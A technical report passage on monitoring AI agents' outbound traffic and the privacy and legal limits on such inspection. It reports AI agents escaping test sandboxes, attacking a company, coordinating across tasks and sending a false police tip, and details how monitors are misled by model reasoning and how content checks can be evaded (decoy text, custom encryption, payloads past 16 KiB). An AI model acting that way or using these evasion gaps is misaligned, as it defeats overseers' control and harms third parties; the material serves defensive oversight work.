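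An agent must read a confidential document to summarize it, but the overseer can restrict where the agent sends data afterwards. This is a form of information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and limits where it can go. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, recommends it as the most useful single control because it also covers conclusions that agents draw by combining sources. For the warehouse memo, the overseer could allow the agent to connect only to its model provider and an internal folder until the session ends, so the agent couldn't email the supplier however it worded the message.

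## Reading content on the agent's own machine

TLS hides an agent's traffic from the network, but the agent's machine has the same text unencrypted before it encrypts a request and after it decrypts the reply. An overseer who runs that machine can read the content there without a proxy. The agent's software still checks the real server's certificate, and programs that pin certificates keep working. Nobody has to install a root certificate that the machine would trust for every website.

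The overseer can take the text from the agent's transcript or copy it from the software library that does the encryption. It can also have programs export their session keys, the temporary secrets that protect each connection, and use these to decrypt recorded traffic.

| Source | Does it cover programs the agent starts? | Can it stop a request? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Only the command and what it printed | Yes, if a monitor checks each tool call first | The agent's own software writes it |
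| Encryption library | Yes, if they use a library the overseer monitors | Yes, in a prototype | A hostile program can use its own encryption |
| Exported session keys | Yes, if they support key export | No | The key file exposes every connection listed in it |
| Intercepting proxy, for comparison | Yes, if the network forces their traffic through it | Yes | Its signing key can impersonate any website |

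An employer whose staff use an agent on a vendor's servers can't tap the library or export the keys, and gets only the records the vendor provides.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Transcripts are usually the easiest source to obtain, because the agent's software already writes them. They also include the user's instructions and often the model's reasoning, which help a reviewer judge whether a request was appropriate.

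Anthropic's search for test runs that had reached the internet by mistake shows that transcripts work well as evidence on a large scale. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in about a day. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished.

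The review missed the fourth incident because Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, and they overlooked one set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August, about seven months after the incident, while assembling material for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training tasks, evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts). The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that contained signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity.

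Anthropic didn't publish the cost of the search. If reviewing a transcript cost one cent, the second stage would have cost $92,000, and having Claude review all 481 million transcripts would have cost $4.8 million. Long agent runs could cost far more than a cent each. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. A small company has far fewer transcripts, but also fewer people to follow up on what a search flags.

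The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to estimate how many others it might have missed. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The first stage also relied on the text containing some sign of internet access. If an agent ran a program that contacted a server without printing the server's address, the transcript might contain nothing to flag.

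Reasoning in a transcript can also mislead the model reviewing it, as happened with Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results.

Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the run where an internal research model attacked a company and then stopped, the monitor raised an alarm because the model's reasoning described the harm it had caused, and the tool calls and results alone weren't enough. An overseer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and follow up on an alarm from either pass. This would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms.

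Anthropic has since added a classifier that runs during high-risk tests. If the model tries to escape its sandbox or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The transcript can therefore be used to prevent such actions, as long as the tool call itself reveals the problem.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript records the command an agent gives, but not everything the command does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that checks a bibliography for invented references. The agent follows a skill, a folder of instructions and helper scripts. An attacker has added a script that uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then runs the normal check.

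The transcript shows one tool call that finished without an error. A record of system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system, shows a program opening a private key and then connecting to the attacker's server. In a real run of the same task without the attack, a single action in the transcript made 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles.

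When the agent writes a script, the transcript usually includes it, so a reviewer can work out what the script was supposed to do. But a script that comes with a skill or an installed package may never appear in the transcript. The poisoned tools in the ShieldNet tests exploited the same gap.

AgentSpy closes part of this gap by running the agent in a virtual machine and recording the system calls and network connections of every process the agent starts. Its rules check for events such as a program reading a private key or contacting a host not on the task's list. They detected four of the five attack categories in the test and raised no false alarms in 50 runs, although the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. AgentSpy records which files and hosts a program used but not the data it sent, so in the example with the stolen keys, the overseer would have to infer that the upload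 contained the key the program had just opened.

Transcripts can also be unclear about what happened and in what order. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that appears to send the same payment instruction twice. The transcript may not show whether the payment tool ran twice or one payment produced two records. If the software restarts partway through, the rebuilt transcript may omit the first call or show a request with no answer. The payment service's log would show whether the payment was made twice.

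An overseer also has to find all the transcripts. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, found that OpenClaw may record scheduled jobs in separate files from the main session. When one OpenClaw agent starts another, the second agent's transcript can label the first agent's instructions as coming from the user. An overseer can check the transcript against the software's log files. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may mean that someone has altered the transcript.

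Some model providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so an employer's transcripts may contain only the agent's actions. The missing reasoning matters more for finding out why the agent sent something than for finding out what it sent.

### Copying text at the encryption library

Most programs use a library such as OpenSSL for encryption. A program passes its readable request to OpenSSL's SSL_write function and gets the readable reply from SSL_read. On Linux, an administrator can attach a small program to these functions using eBPF, a feature that runs such programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. The attached program copies the text whenever a process calls either function. This works for the agent and the programs it starts, without changes to any of them.

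Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used this method to capture what an agent sends to its model provider and what comes back. AgentSight also records system calls, and it matches them to the model's replies using three clues:

- whether the agent started the process, directly or through another process
- whether the action came within a fraction of a second after the reply
- whether the reply contained the same file name, address or command

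A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for signs of trouble.

In one test, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with hidden text that made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model correctly judged that the agent was under attack. AgentSight only observes, so it couldn't have stopped the upload. The test was a single staged attack with no harmless sessions for comparison, so it gives no false positive rate. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average.

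AgentSight follows the agent's own processes and the ones they start, so it can miss harm that happens later. For example, if planted text makes an agent schedule a script to run in an hour, the operating system's scheduler will start the script, not the agent, and perhaps after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by labeling each exchange with the model and attaching that label to the processes, files and connections that result from it. When the scheduler opens the script, the new process takes on the script's label, which links it to the original exchange.

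AgentLoupe traced a scheduled attack of this kind and a case in which one session left a malicious instruction in a file and a later session followed it. It slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the labels are wrong. If a label spreads too easily, a single exchange could be linked to much of what happens on the machine.

An overseer can also use labels to block data without anyone reading it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules in the kernel, including rules about where data came from. An overseer could use it to stop any process that has read a project's password file from connecting to the network. The rule would also cover a script that the agent started, and encoding the password first wouldn't get around it. But it would cut the agent off from its model provider unless the overseer made an exception,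 and that exception would let the password reach the provider.

ActPlane slowed agents' work by 1.9%, and it slowed a more demanding test, compiling an operating system kernel, by up to 8.4%. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviors that occurred without it. It doesn't inspect file contents, so it can't detect a secret in a normally harmless file.

These probes have to run in the same kernel as the agent's programs. If the agent is in a virtual machine with its own kernel, the overseer must install them inside the virtual machine, where an agent that gained administrator rights could remove them.

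### Holding data until a check finishes

To stop a leak, an overseer has to read the text and decide whether to allow it before the data leaves. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a prototype that does this while leaving the agent's encryption intact. When an agent in a container uploads a file to api.github.com, the process is as follows.

1. The agent's software asks the kernel to open a connection. A small eBPF program records the intended address and redirects the connection to a relay on the same machine. Nothing has gone to GitHub yet.
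2. The relay identifies the process and container responsible and reads the first bytes, which normally include the server's name.
3. A verifier in a separate container checks the overseer's rules and signs its decision. An approval covers only this connection and works only once. If no decision arrives by the deadline (one second in the tests), the relay closes the connection.
4. If the verifier approves, the relay connects to GitHub and passes the TLS handshake through. The agent's software receives GitHub's genuine certificate and checks it as usual.
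5. The agent's software passes its request to the encryption library. A probe there copies the readable text and sends it to a classifier.
6. The relay holds the encrypted request until the classifier has scored the text. It then forwards the request or closes the connection.

The relay never has the session keys, so it can't decrypt anything itself. It matches each piece of readable text to the encrypted data that follows it.

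Gopalakrishna's first version checked only the first piece of data on each connection. In the test, an agent sent a harmless request and then, over the same connection, one containing something like a card number, and both reached the server. The revised version checks every write (each block of data a program gives the encryption library). It let the first request through and stopped the second. This worked with two ways of installing OpenSSL and with Go's built-in encryption, which a probe on OpenSSL alone would miss.

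For connections within one machine, the connection check (steps 1 to 4) added a median delay of 4.3 milliseconds, and 95% of delays were under 6.8 milliseconds. When six containers opened 600 connections on a small test cluster, the median rose to 18 milliseconds. Both medians are short compared with a typical call to a language model.

Those figures don't include the content check, and the paper doesn't report how long the check takes. Every write needs its own score, so the delay will depend mostly on the classifier. The prototype's classifier is a placeholder, a simple statistical formula that looks for signs such as sensitive words and numbers that resemble card numbers. A real deployment would need a better one, which would probably be slower. The tests therefore show that the system can hold and release data correctly, but not how well it would detect leaks.

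The probe copies at most 16 KiB (about 16,000 characters) of each write. In one of Gopalakrishna's tests, the gate released a 40 KiB write after checking only the first 16 KiB. An attacker could exploit this by planting instructions for the agent to put stolen data at the end of a long document. The gate also checks only what the agent sends, so it could sometimes stop an agent from acting on planted text, but not from reading it.

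Gopalakrishna, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author, and nobody else seems to have tested the system. The content check has run only within a single machine, on connections that use TLS 1.2, the older version of the protocol. It doesn't yet support Rustls, an encryption library for programs written in Rust. The classifier would also need extra software to read the compressed headers in HTTP/2.

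Gopalakrishna intends the content check for honest agents that receive hostile text, not for hostile code. If a hostile program does its own encryption, the probe captures no readable text, so the relay closes the connection. But the program could instead pass harmless text through the library as a decoy while sending the real data another way, or change the text after the probe copies it but before the library encrypts it.

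The connection check is stronger because the program can't avoid the kernel. In the tests, the check held connections from child processes and renamed programs, as well as a direct connection that had bypassed an ordinary proxy setting. An overseer who expects hostile code can rely on it to limit destinations if the container is secure, but shouldn't rely on the content check.

### Exporting session keys

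Many programs can save their session keys to a file, usually the one named in the SSLKEYLOGFILE setting. The overseer records the encrypted traffic separately and uses the keys to decrypt it. *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* (Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) specifies the file's format. Each line contains the type of secret, the random number from the connection's ClientHello and the secret itself. The random number is readable in the recorded traffic, so an analysis tool can match each secret to its connection.

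Logging encryption keys to a file lets the overseer read the full requests and replies in recorded traffic without a proxy or a probe. It also works with QUIC, which web proxies often can't handle, and the file can include the secret needed to read a server name hidden by Encrypted Client Hello. But key logging can't block anything, and it covers only programs that support it. The overseer can find the connections it missed by looking for recorded ones that have no matching key.

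The specification states that the method "MUST NOT be used in a production system". Anyone who gets the file can decrypt the connections whose keys it contains, including traffic they recorded earlier. TLS 1.3 normally prevents this by using temporary keys that both sides discard. If a connection is still open, someone with its keys may also be able to change the data. With TLS 1.2, the exported secret lets its holder resume the connection and impersonate either side.

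A stolen key file is still less dangerous in one respect than a proxy's stolen signing key. The file's TLS 1.3 secrets expose only the connections they belong to, while a thief can use the signing key to impersonate any website in future connections.

Thomson and colleagues intend key export for systems where TLS protects only test data. A laboratory's sandbox with invented files may fit that description, but the agent's connection to the model provider often carries a real API key. The laboratory can keep that key outside the sandbox, as Anthropic now asks evaluators to do.

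### When the inspector doesn't control the machine

A company's network may carry traffic from machines the company doesn't control, such as a contractor's laptop that runs a coding agent. Cryptographers have proposed ways to check such traffic without reading all of it.

Multi-context TLS (mcTLS) modifies TLS so that the two ends of a connection can give an inspection device access to only part of the data in readable form. According to *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019), the endpoints can limit what the device may read and what it may change. An agent's software could share the path of a request, for example, but keep the body private. mcTLS remains a research design, and its main drawback is that both the agent and the server have to support the modified protocol, which ordinary websites don't.

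BlindBox lets the device search for suspicious words without decrypting the traffic. The sender transmits everything twice, once over ordinary TLS and once in an encrypted form that the device can compare with its encrypted rules. The device detects which rules match, and in one version a match lets it decrypt the traffic.

Besides doubling the data, BlindBox has to prepare its rules again for every session, which is its largest overhead. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Encrypted Traffic Inspection over Network Middleboxes* (2021) lists PrivDPI, a 2019 successor that reuses prepared rules to reduce this work. BlindBox also needs support at both ends and is not in general use. It would be a poor defense against an agent that sends data to an accomplice, because it relies on the receiver to check that the two copies match. Like other keyword searches, it would also miss a paraphrase.

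Zero-knowledge middleboxes reveal the least. With each message, the agent's machine sends a mathematical proof that the encrypted text follows a rule, for instance that a DNS query isn't for a blocked site. The proof reveals only that the message complies, and the middlebox can drop any message without a valid proof. Grubbs, Arun and colleagues (2021) made this work with standard TLS 1.3 in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, so servers don't need to change.

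The device needed only 2 to 5 milliseconds to check each proof, but the user's machine took much longer to create one. In a talk, Grubbs, Arun and colleagues (2022) called the method too slow for interactive web browsing. *Zombie*, by Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, later reduced the delay by doing most of the work between requests and letting some traffic continue before its proof was ready. They describe their system as on "the verge of practicality", and it remains a research system.

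A hostile program can't fake a valid proof, which makes this method more robust than a probe at the encryption library. But the rule has to be an exact calculation. A machine could prove that a message contains none of 10,000 listed account numbers, but no exact calculation can determine whether the message reveals a company's plans.

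## Privacy and legal limits on inspection

Much of the text an overseer reads will be about people who never chose to deal with the agent, whether the overseer decrypts traffic at a proxy or reads it on the agent's machine. European privacy law and US wiretap law limit what the overseer may read. In Europe, even a list of destinations can count as personal data, which is data about an identifiable person.

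### Whose data the traffic contains

Suppose a support worker at an online pharmacy asks an agent to answer a complaint about a late delivery. The agent opens the order, reads the email thread and asks its model to draft a reply. That one request could contain data about four people:

- the support worker, whose instructions show what they are working on and how well
- a colleague who left notes on the order
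- the customer, whose prescription is in the record
- the customer's daughter, who wrote the complaint and mentioned her father's dementia

The support worker knows about the agent, and the colleague may. The daughter almost certainly doesn't.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's privacy regulator, the AEPD, separates an agent's users from the people its task concerns and from others whose data happens to be in the same files. This last group can be large. In one of the guide's examples, someone needs to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. Asking the organizer about that one name avoids exposing every guest, as downloading the list would. If an agent downloaded the list, every guest's data would also end up in the overseer's content-level log, so giving an agent less to read makes the log less sensitive too.

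AEPD points out that an agent's calls to outside services may contain personal data and that users may never see these calls. An overseer therefore can't count on users to notice when an agent sends too much personal data.

### Is it only machine traffic?

*Egress Control for AI Agents*, a practitioner's guide, describes agent traffic as "machine traffic rather than an employee's browsing" and concludes that this usually makes the privacy question much easier. This is partly true, because an agent in its own sandbox has no personal banking to do, and monitoring won't deter it from looking up a medical symptom as it might deter an employee.

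Privacy law depends mainly on whom the data is about, not on whether a person or software sent it. A pharmacy customer's prescription, for example, is just as private when software handles it. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, suggests analyzing an agent that books business trips as if an office assistant or an outside travel agency were doing the job.

The practitioner's guide warns against logging full request bodies by default, because they contain prompts, documents and customer data. It recommends storing each body's size and hash (a short code computed from the text) instead. The overseer can later use the hash to check whether the agent sent an exact copy of a known file, but not to find out what else it sent.

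How well the machine-traffic argument works depends on what the agent is for:

| Deployment | Whose data is in the traffic | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on invented data | Almost nobody's, apart from the staff running it | Yes, until the agent reaches a real system |
| Company coding agent | Developers, and customers whose records are in test files or databases | Partly |
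| Personal agent with access to email and a bank account | The user, and everyone who writes to the user or exchanges money with them | Hardly at all |

Evaluations can unexpectedly become harmful. In one test that was supposed to be offline, Claude reached a real company's database. A content-level log of that test could contain the company's records, so the overseer would need to restrict access to the log while keeping it as evidence.

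Most source code isn't personal, but developers sometimes copy a customer's record into a test to reproduce a bug. Their prompts also show when they work and what they struggle with. A developer might use the company's agent to draft a letter to their landlord.

Personal agents are the hardest case. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, expects them to pay for goods, book flights and help with household finances, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI*. The risks in the ICO's *Tech futures* report include the concentration of personal information in such assistants and the unintended use or inference of special category data, which includes health, religion and political opinions. A bank statement can reveal all three through payments to a clinic, a church and a political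 party. The ICO published the report in January 2026 as early thinking, not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company that provides an AI agent, including when the company inspects the agent's traffic. This is true even if the user is exempt because they use the agent purely for their own household.

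### How the GDPR applies to a decrypting proxy

If the company in the sample session decrypts its coding agent's uploads to GitHub to catch passwords, the GDPR requires it to have a specific purpose and not to reuse the data for an incompatible one. The company generally couldn't use uploads it collected for security to rank developers by how often they ask the agent for help.

Inspection needs a legal basis. Employees' consent rarely provides one, because they can't freely refuse their employer. Companies usually rely on legitimate interests instead, which requires that the company has a clear and lawful aim, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people affected don't outweigh it. Special category data, such as health information, also requires a separate exception. This is a serious obstacle to scanning a whole mailbox, which is likely to contain such data.

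Inspection isn't necessary if something less intrusive would work as well. For example, the company might be able to keep the database password out of the agent's sandbox. If it still needs to decrypt traffic, it should read only the relevant connections and delete its copies of harmless uploads. It must also tell the developers what it reads, why, and how long it keeps the data.

Notifying outsiders is harder. The GDPR generally requires a company to inform people whose data it got from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. The pharmacy could describe its inspection in its public privacy notice, although the customer's daughter may never read it.

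The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body of national privacy regulators, discussed TLS interception in its 2017 opinion on data processing at work. In its example, an employer wants to decrypt staff traffic to look for anything malicious. The Working Party considered monitoring all of the employees' online activity disproportionate and wanted the employer to investigate less invasive options first. If some interception proved strictly necessary, the employer should:

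- avoid permanent logs, for instance by blocking suspicious traffic and letting the user ask for a review
- store log data only when the equipment detects an incident, if it has to log at all
- consider leaving private webmail, online banking and health sites encrypted
- publish rules on who may open suspicious log data, and when
- review at least once a year whether something less invasive would do

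The opinion isn't binding, and the Working Party wrote it mainly about the law that the GDPR replaced, but its reasoning still fits agents well. The Working Party preferred blocking websites to continuous monitoring wherever blocking would achieve the aim. An agent usually needs access to far fewer sites than a person does, so an employer that decrypts all traffic without first trying an allowlist would have trouble showing that decryption was necessary.

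### The messages that cost an employee his job

The leading European case on reading employees' messages comes from the European Court of Human Rights. The court is separate from the EU, but all EU countries and the UK have signed the treaty it applies. A Romanian company told an employee, Mr. Bărbulescu, to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers, and in July 2007 it recorded his messages for nine days. When the company showed him charts of his internet use, he replied that he had used the account only for work. Fifty minutes later, it gave him a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate, and it later dismissed him.

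A smaller panel of judges found no violation in 2016, but the Grand Chamber disagreed in 2017. It held that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence, as explained in Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach*. The full judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, tells national courts what to consider in such cases:

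| Factor | What it could mean for a company's agents |
|---|---|
| Advance notice of the monitoring and its nature | Tell staff before the proxy starts decrypting |
| How much the employer monitors, for how long, and how many people see the results | Limit the hosts, the period and the reviewers |
| Reasons, which must be weightier for content than for the flow of messages | Explain why a destination log isn't enough |
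| Less intrusive alternatives | Try allowlists and narrower access first |
| Consequences for the employee and use of the results | Don't turn a security record into a performance review |
| Safeguards, especially against reading content without notice | Control who can open stored bodies |

Mr. Bărbulescu had signed a policy that banned personal use of company equipment. But he doesn't appear to have been warned in advance how far the monitoring would go, or that the company might read his messages. A rule that staff may use the agent only for work therefore doesn't replace a warning that someone may read what they type. The court added that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

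National rules can be stricter. When the court surveyed them, employers in Germany and Portugal had to stop reading once it was clear that a message was private. A scanner that inspects message bodies can't always tell that a message is private without reading it.

### Destination logs are personal data too

A host-level log is less intrusive than a content-level one, but the GDPR applies to both if someone can connect the entries to a person. The European Court of Human Rights also protects information obtained by monitoring someone's internet use. The Working Party warned that metadata can reveal as much about a person's life as content. For example, a host-level log could show that a user's agent contacted a fertility clinic, an employment lawyer and two recruiters in one week.

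Replacing a developer's name with a number in a traffic log makes casual snooping harder, but the log is still personal data for a company that can look up the number. Running all the agents under one shared account doesn't necessarily make the log anonymous either, because if only one developer was working at 11 p.m., the time identifies them. An overseer who guesses from packet sizes what that developer is doing is also handling personal data.

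### What regulators advised in 2026

The most detailed recent guidance on interception is the *Recommandation sur le déploiement d’un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026), a non-binding text that CNIL, France's privacy regulator, adopted in January. It covers proxies that filter employees' web access and decrypt HTTPS to find malicious files.

CNIL recommends not decrypting traffic to sites that pose no specific risk, such as those of banks, health services and public authorities. The employer shouldn't keep the contents of decrypted requests unless it detects something malicious, and should normally keep logs of visits for six months to a year. CNIL notes that decryption gives the proxy full web addresses, which can contain personal data, so a request-level log needs more protection than a list of hosts. If an outside vendor categorizes sites for the employer, the employer should send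 it only domain names.

An employer should also carry out a formal impact assessment if its proxy meets at least two of four criteria: it handles sensitive data, collects data on a large scale, affects vulnerable people, or monitors people systematically. Employees can count as vulnerable because their employer has power over them, so a proxy that continuously decrypts traffic from their AI agents would probably require an assessment.

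CNIL's advice doesn't settle whether an overseer may search what agents send out, because it doesn't cover the analysis of outgoing traffic or data loss prevention (DLP) tools. CNIL (2026) confirmed in its summary of the public consultation that the advice doesn't cover endpoint detection software either. The Working Party did discuss DLP for employees' email. It wanted the rules for flagging a message to be transparent to users, and it wanted senders to be warned and able to cancel a flagged email before it went out.

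AEPD's guide is about agents but not specifically about intercepting their traffic. To make agents traceable, it recommends recording the information they process and the services they use, including inputs and outputs. But it also recommends logging only essential information, replacing users' names with codes and deleting entries on a schedule. Someone whose prompts are in the logs may be entitled to a copy of them.

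AEPD suggests that a component shared by several activities record only where each request came from and its type, while each activity keeps any content it needs in its own log. This would ease the conflict, because a shared proxy set up this way would keep the pharmacy's prescriptions out of a log that the software team can read. But separate logs would make it harder to notice agents coordinating across tasks, as OpenAI's agents did through their package repository.

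### Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Organizations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties don't yet apply to most of the systems they will cover. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date.

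The stand-alone high-risk category is defined by use, including employment, credit assessment and education, so acting on its own doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that writes a payment importer normally wouldn't. A tool that used agents' logs to evaluate developers' performance probably would be, even if the agents themselves weren't.

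The logs the Act requires must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act doesn't require a copy of every request body, and the agent's own software can produce the events. That makes the Act a reason to plan for logs, but not by itself a reason to intercept TLS. Where the Act and CNIL's rules are both relevant, keeping event logs for six months to a year would usually meet the Act's minimum and stay within CNIL's range.

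The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, has been preparing guidelines with the European Commission on how the Act fits with data protection law. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised publication in 2026.

### US wiretap law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so the first legal obstacle there is the federal Wiretap Act, which bans intentionally intercepting the contents of electronic communications unless an exception applies. A decrypting proxy reads contents on their way to the server, so its operator should make sure an exception applies. An overseer who copies text at the encryption library probably should too, because the copying happens as the program sends the message.

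The consent exception allows someone to intercept a communication if they are a party to it or if a party has agreed in advance, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. When a company's agent uses the company's GitHub account, the company has a strong claim to be a party. If the agent uses an employee's private email account, the company should get the employee's consent. Courts don't seem to have settled who the party is when an agent composes a message by itself.

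Consent to monitoring covers only what the person agreed to. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), an employee had accepted monitoring of her sales calls, and her employer listened to a personal call about a job interview. A federal appeals court held that her consent let the employer listen to a personal call only long enough to tell whether it was personal. By the same reasoning, a developer who agrees to monitoring of a coding agent hasn't necessarily agreed to let the company read a personal mailbox that the agent opens.

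The provider exception lets a communications provider's staff intercept messages when doing so is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. A company that runs its own network may be able to rely on this exception, though clear consent is a safer legal basis. The exception fits a search for stolen credentials better than it fits reading all messages in case some reveal a problem.

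The law treats stored messages differently from messages in transit. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court held that an employer hadn't intercepted an email by searching for it on its own server after transmission. The court also held that the Stored Communications Act didn't forbid the search, because the company ran the email system. This suggests that reviewing transcripts stored on a company's own machines carries less legal risk under wiretap law than reading the same text in transit.

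A host-level log doesn't normally contain contents. A separate federal law restricts recording addressing information, but has exceptions for users' consent and for running and protecting a network. It is less clear whether full web addresses count as contents. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), an appeals court decided that the addresses in that case, which identified users and the pages they were viewing, weren't contents, but said that an address containing someone's search terms could be.

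State law can require more. California generally requires every party's consent before an outsider reads a message in transit. The company is usually a party to its own agent's conversations, but an outside inspection vendor may not be. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let a lawsuit proceed over Google's AI tools for customer calls, partly because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes. Other judges have asked whether a vendor actually used the data, so an overseer's contract should at least ban the vendor from using it for its own purposes. New York requires employers who monitor email or internet use to notify new employees in writing.

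California's consumer privacy law also covers employees' data. *Web Filtering* (2025), by the US law firm Fox Rothschild, recommends that California employers follow the approach of CNIL, France's data protection authority, which includes limits on decryption and on keeping the contents of requests.

### Ways to reduce exposure

Each way of protecting people's privacy costs the overseer some evidence, and measures designed for employees don't always suit agents.

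**Exempting destinations** keeps the most sensitive connections out of the proxy. CNIL's examples would protect a person who checks a bank balance at work, but a personal agent's mistakes may do the most damage at a bank. Exempting public authorities would also have prevented anyone relying on decrypted traffic from seeing the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. An overseer could leave traffic to such sites encrypted and have the agent ask its user before submitting anything to them.

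Scanning traffic without storing it lets a proxy block a leaked password without creating an archive that thieves could steal. However, the overseer can't go back and look for leaks the scanner missed. If someone discovers a new kind of leak in June, the overseer can't search April's traffic for it.

Masking replaces names, account numbers and other details before the text is stored. It works only if the software detects those details, and the detection tool Presidio missed nearly all of the most sensitive ones in tests by Vats and colleagues. Masking can also remove evidence that a reviewer needs. If every account number becomes "[ACCOUNT]", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent sent the right customer's number. Replacing each number with its own code still allows that comparison, but anyone who holds the key can recover the original numbers.

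Keeping traffic content for only a short time limits how much a thief or a curious colleague can find, but it can also destroy evidence. In Anthropic's incidents, a 30-day limit would have removed the evidence of the false police tip before anyone found it, and even a six-month limit would have removed the evidence of the January incident. An overseer who wants to delete content quickly therefore has to review it quickly, but can keep a less sensitive log of destinations for longer.

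**Opening content only after an alert** keeps reviewers from browsing ordinary messages. But each false alarm exposes a harmless message to a reviewer, so a higher false positive rate means less privacy as well as more wasted time. Even the language-model judge in *AgentLeak* would expose hundreds of harmless messages for every 10,000 it read. Reviewers who see only alerts also never learn what the detector misses. Opening a small random sample would help them find out, but they would read some innocent people's messages.

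Automated review before human review can greatly reduce the number of messages that people read, as it did in Anthropic's search of its transcripts. The GDPR still applies when only software reads a message. If the reviewing model runs on another company's servers, that company also receives the personal data.

An alert shouldn't lead automatically to punishment. The GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. If a developer's agent uploads a password, someone should find out before disciplining anyone whether the developer asked for the upload, the agent made a mistake, or the agent followed malicious instructions on a web page.
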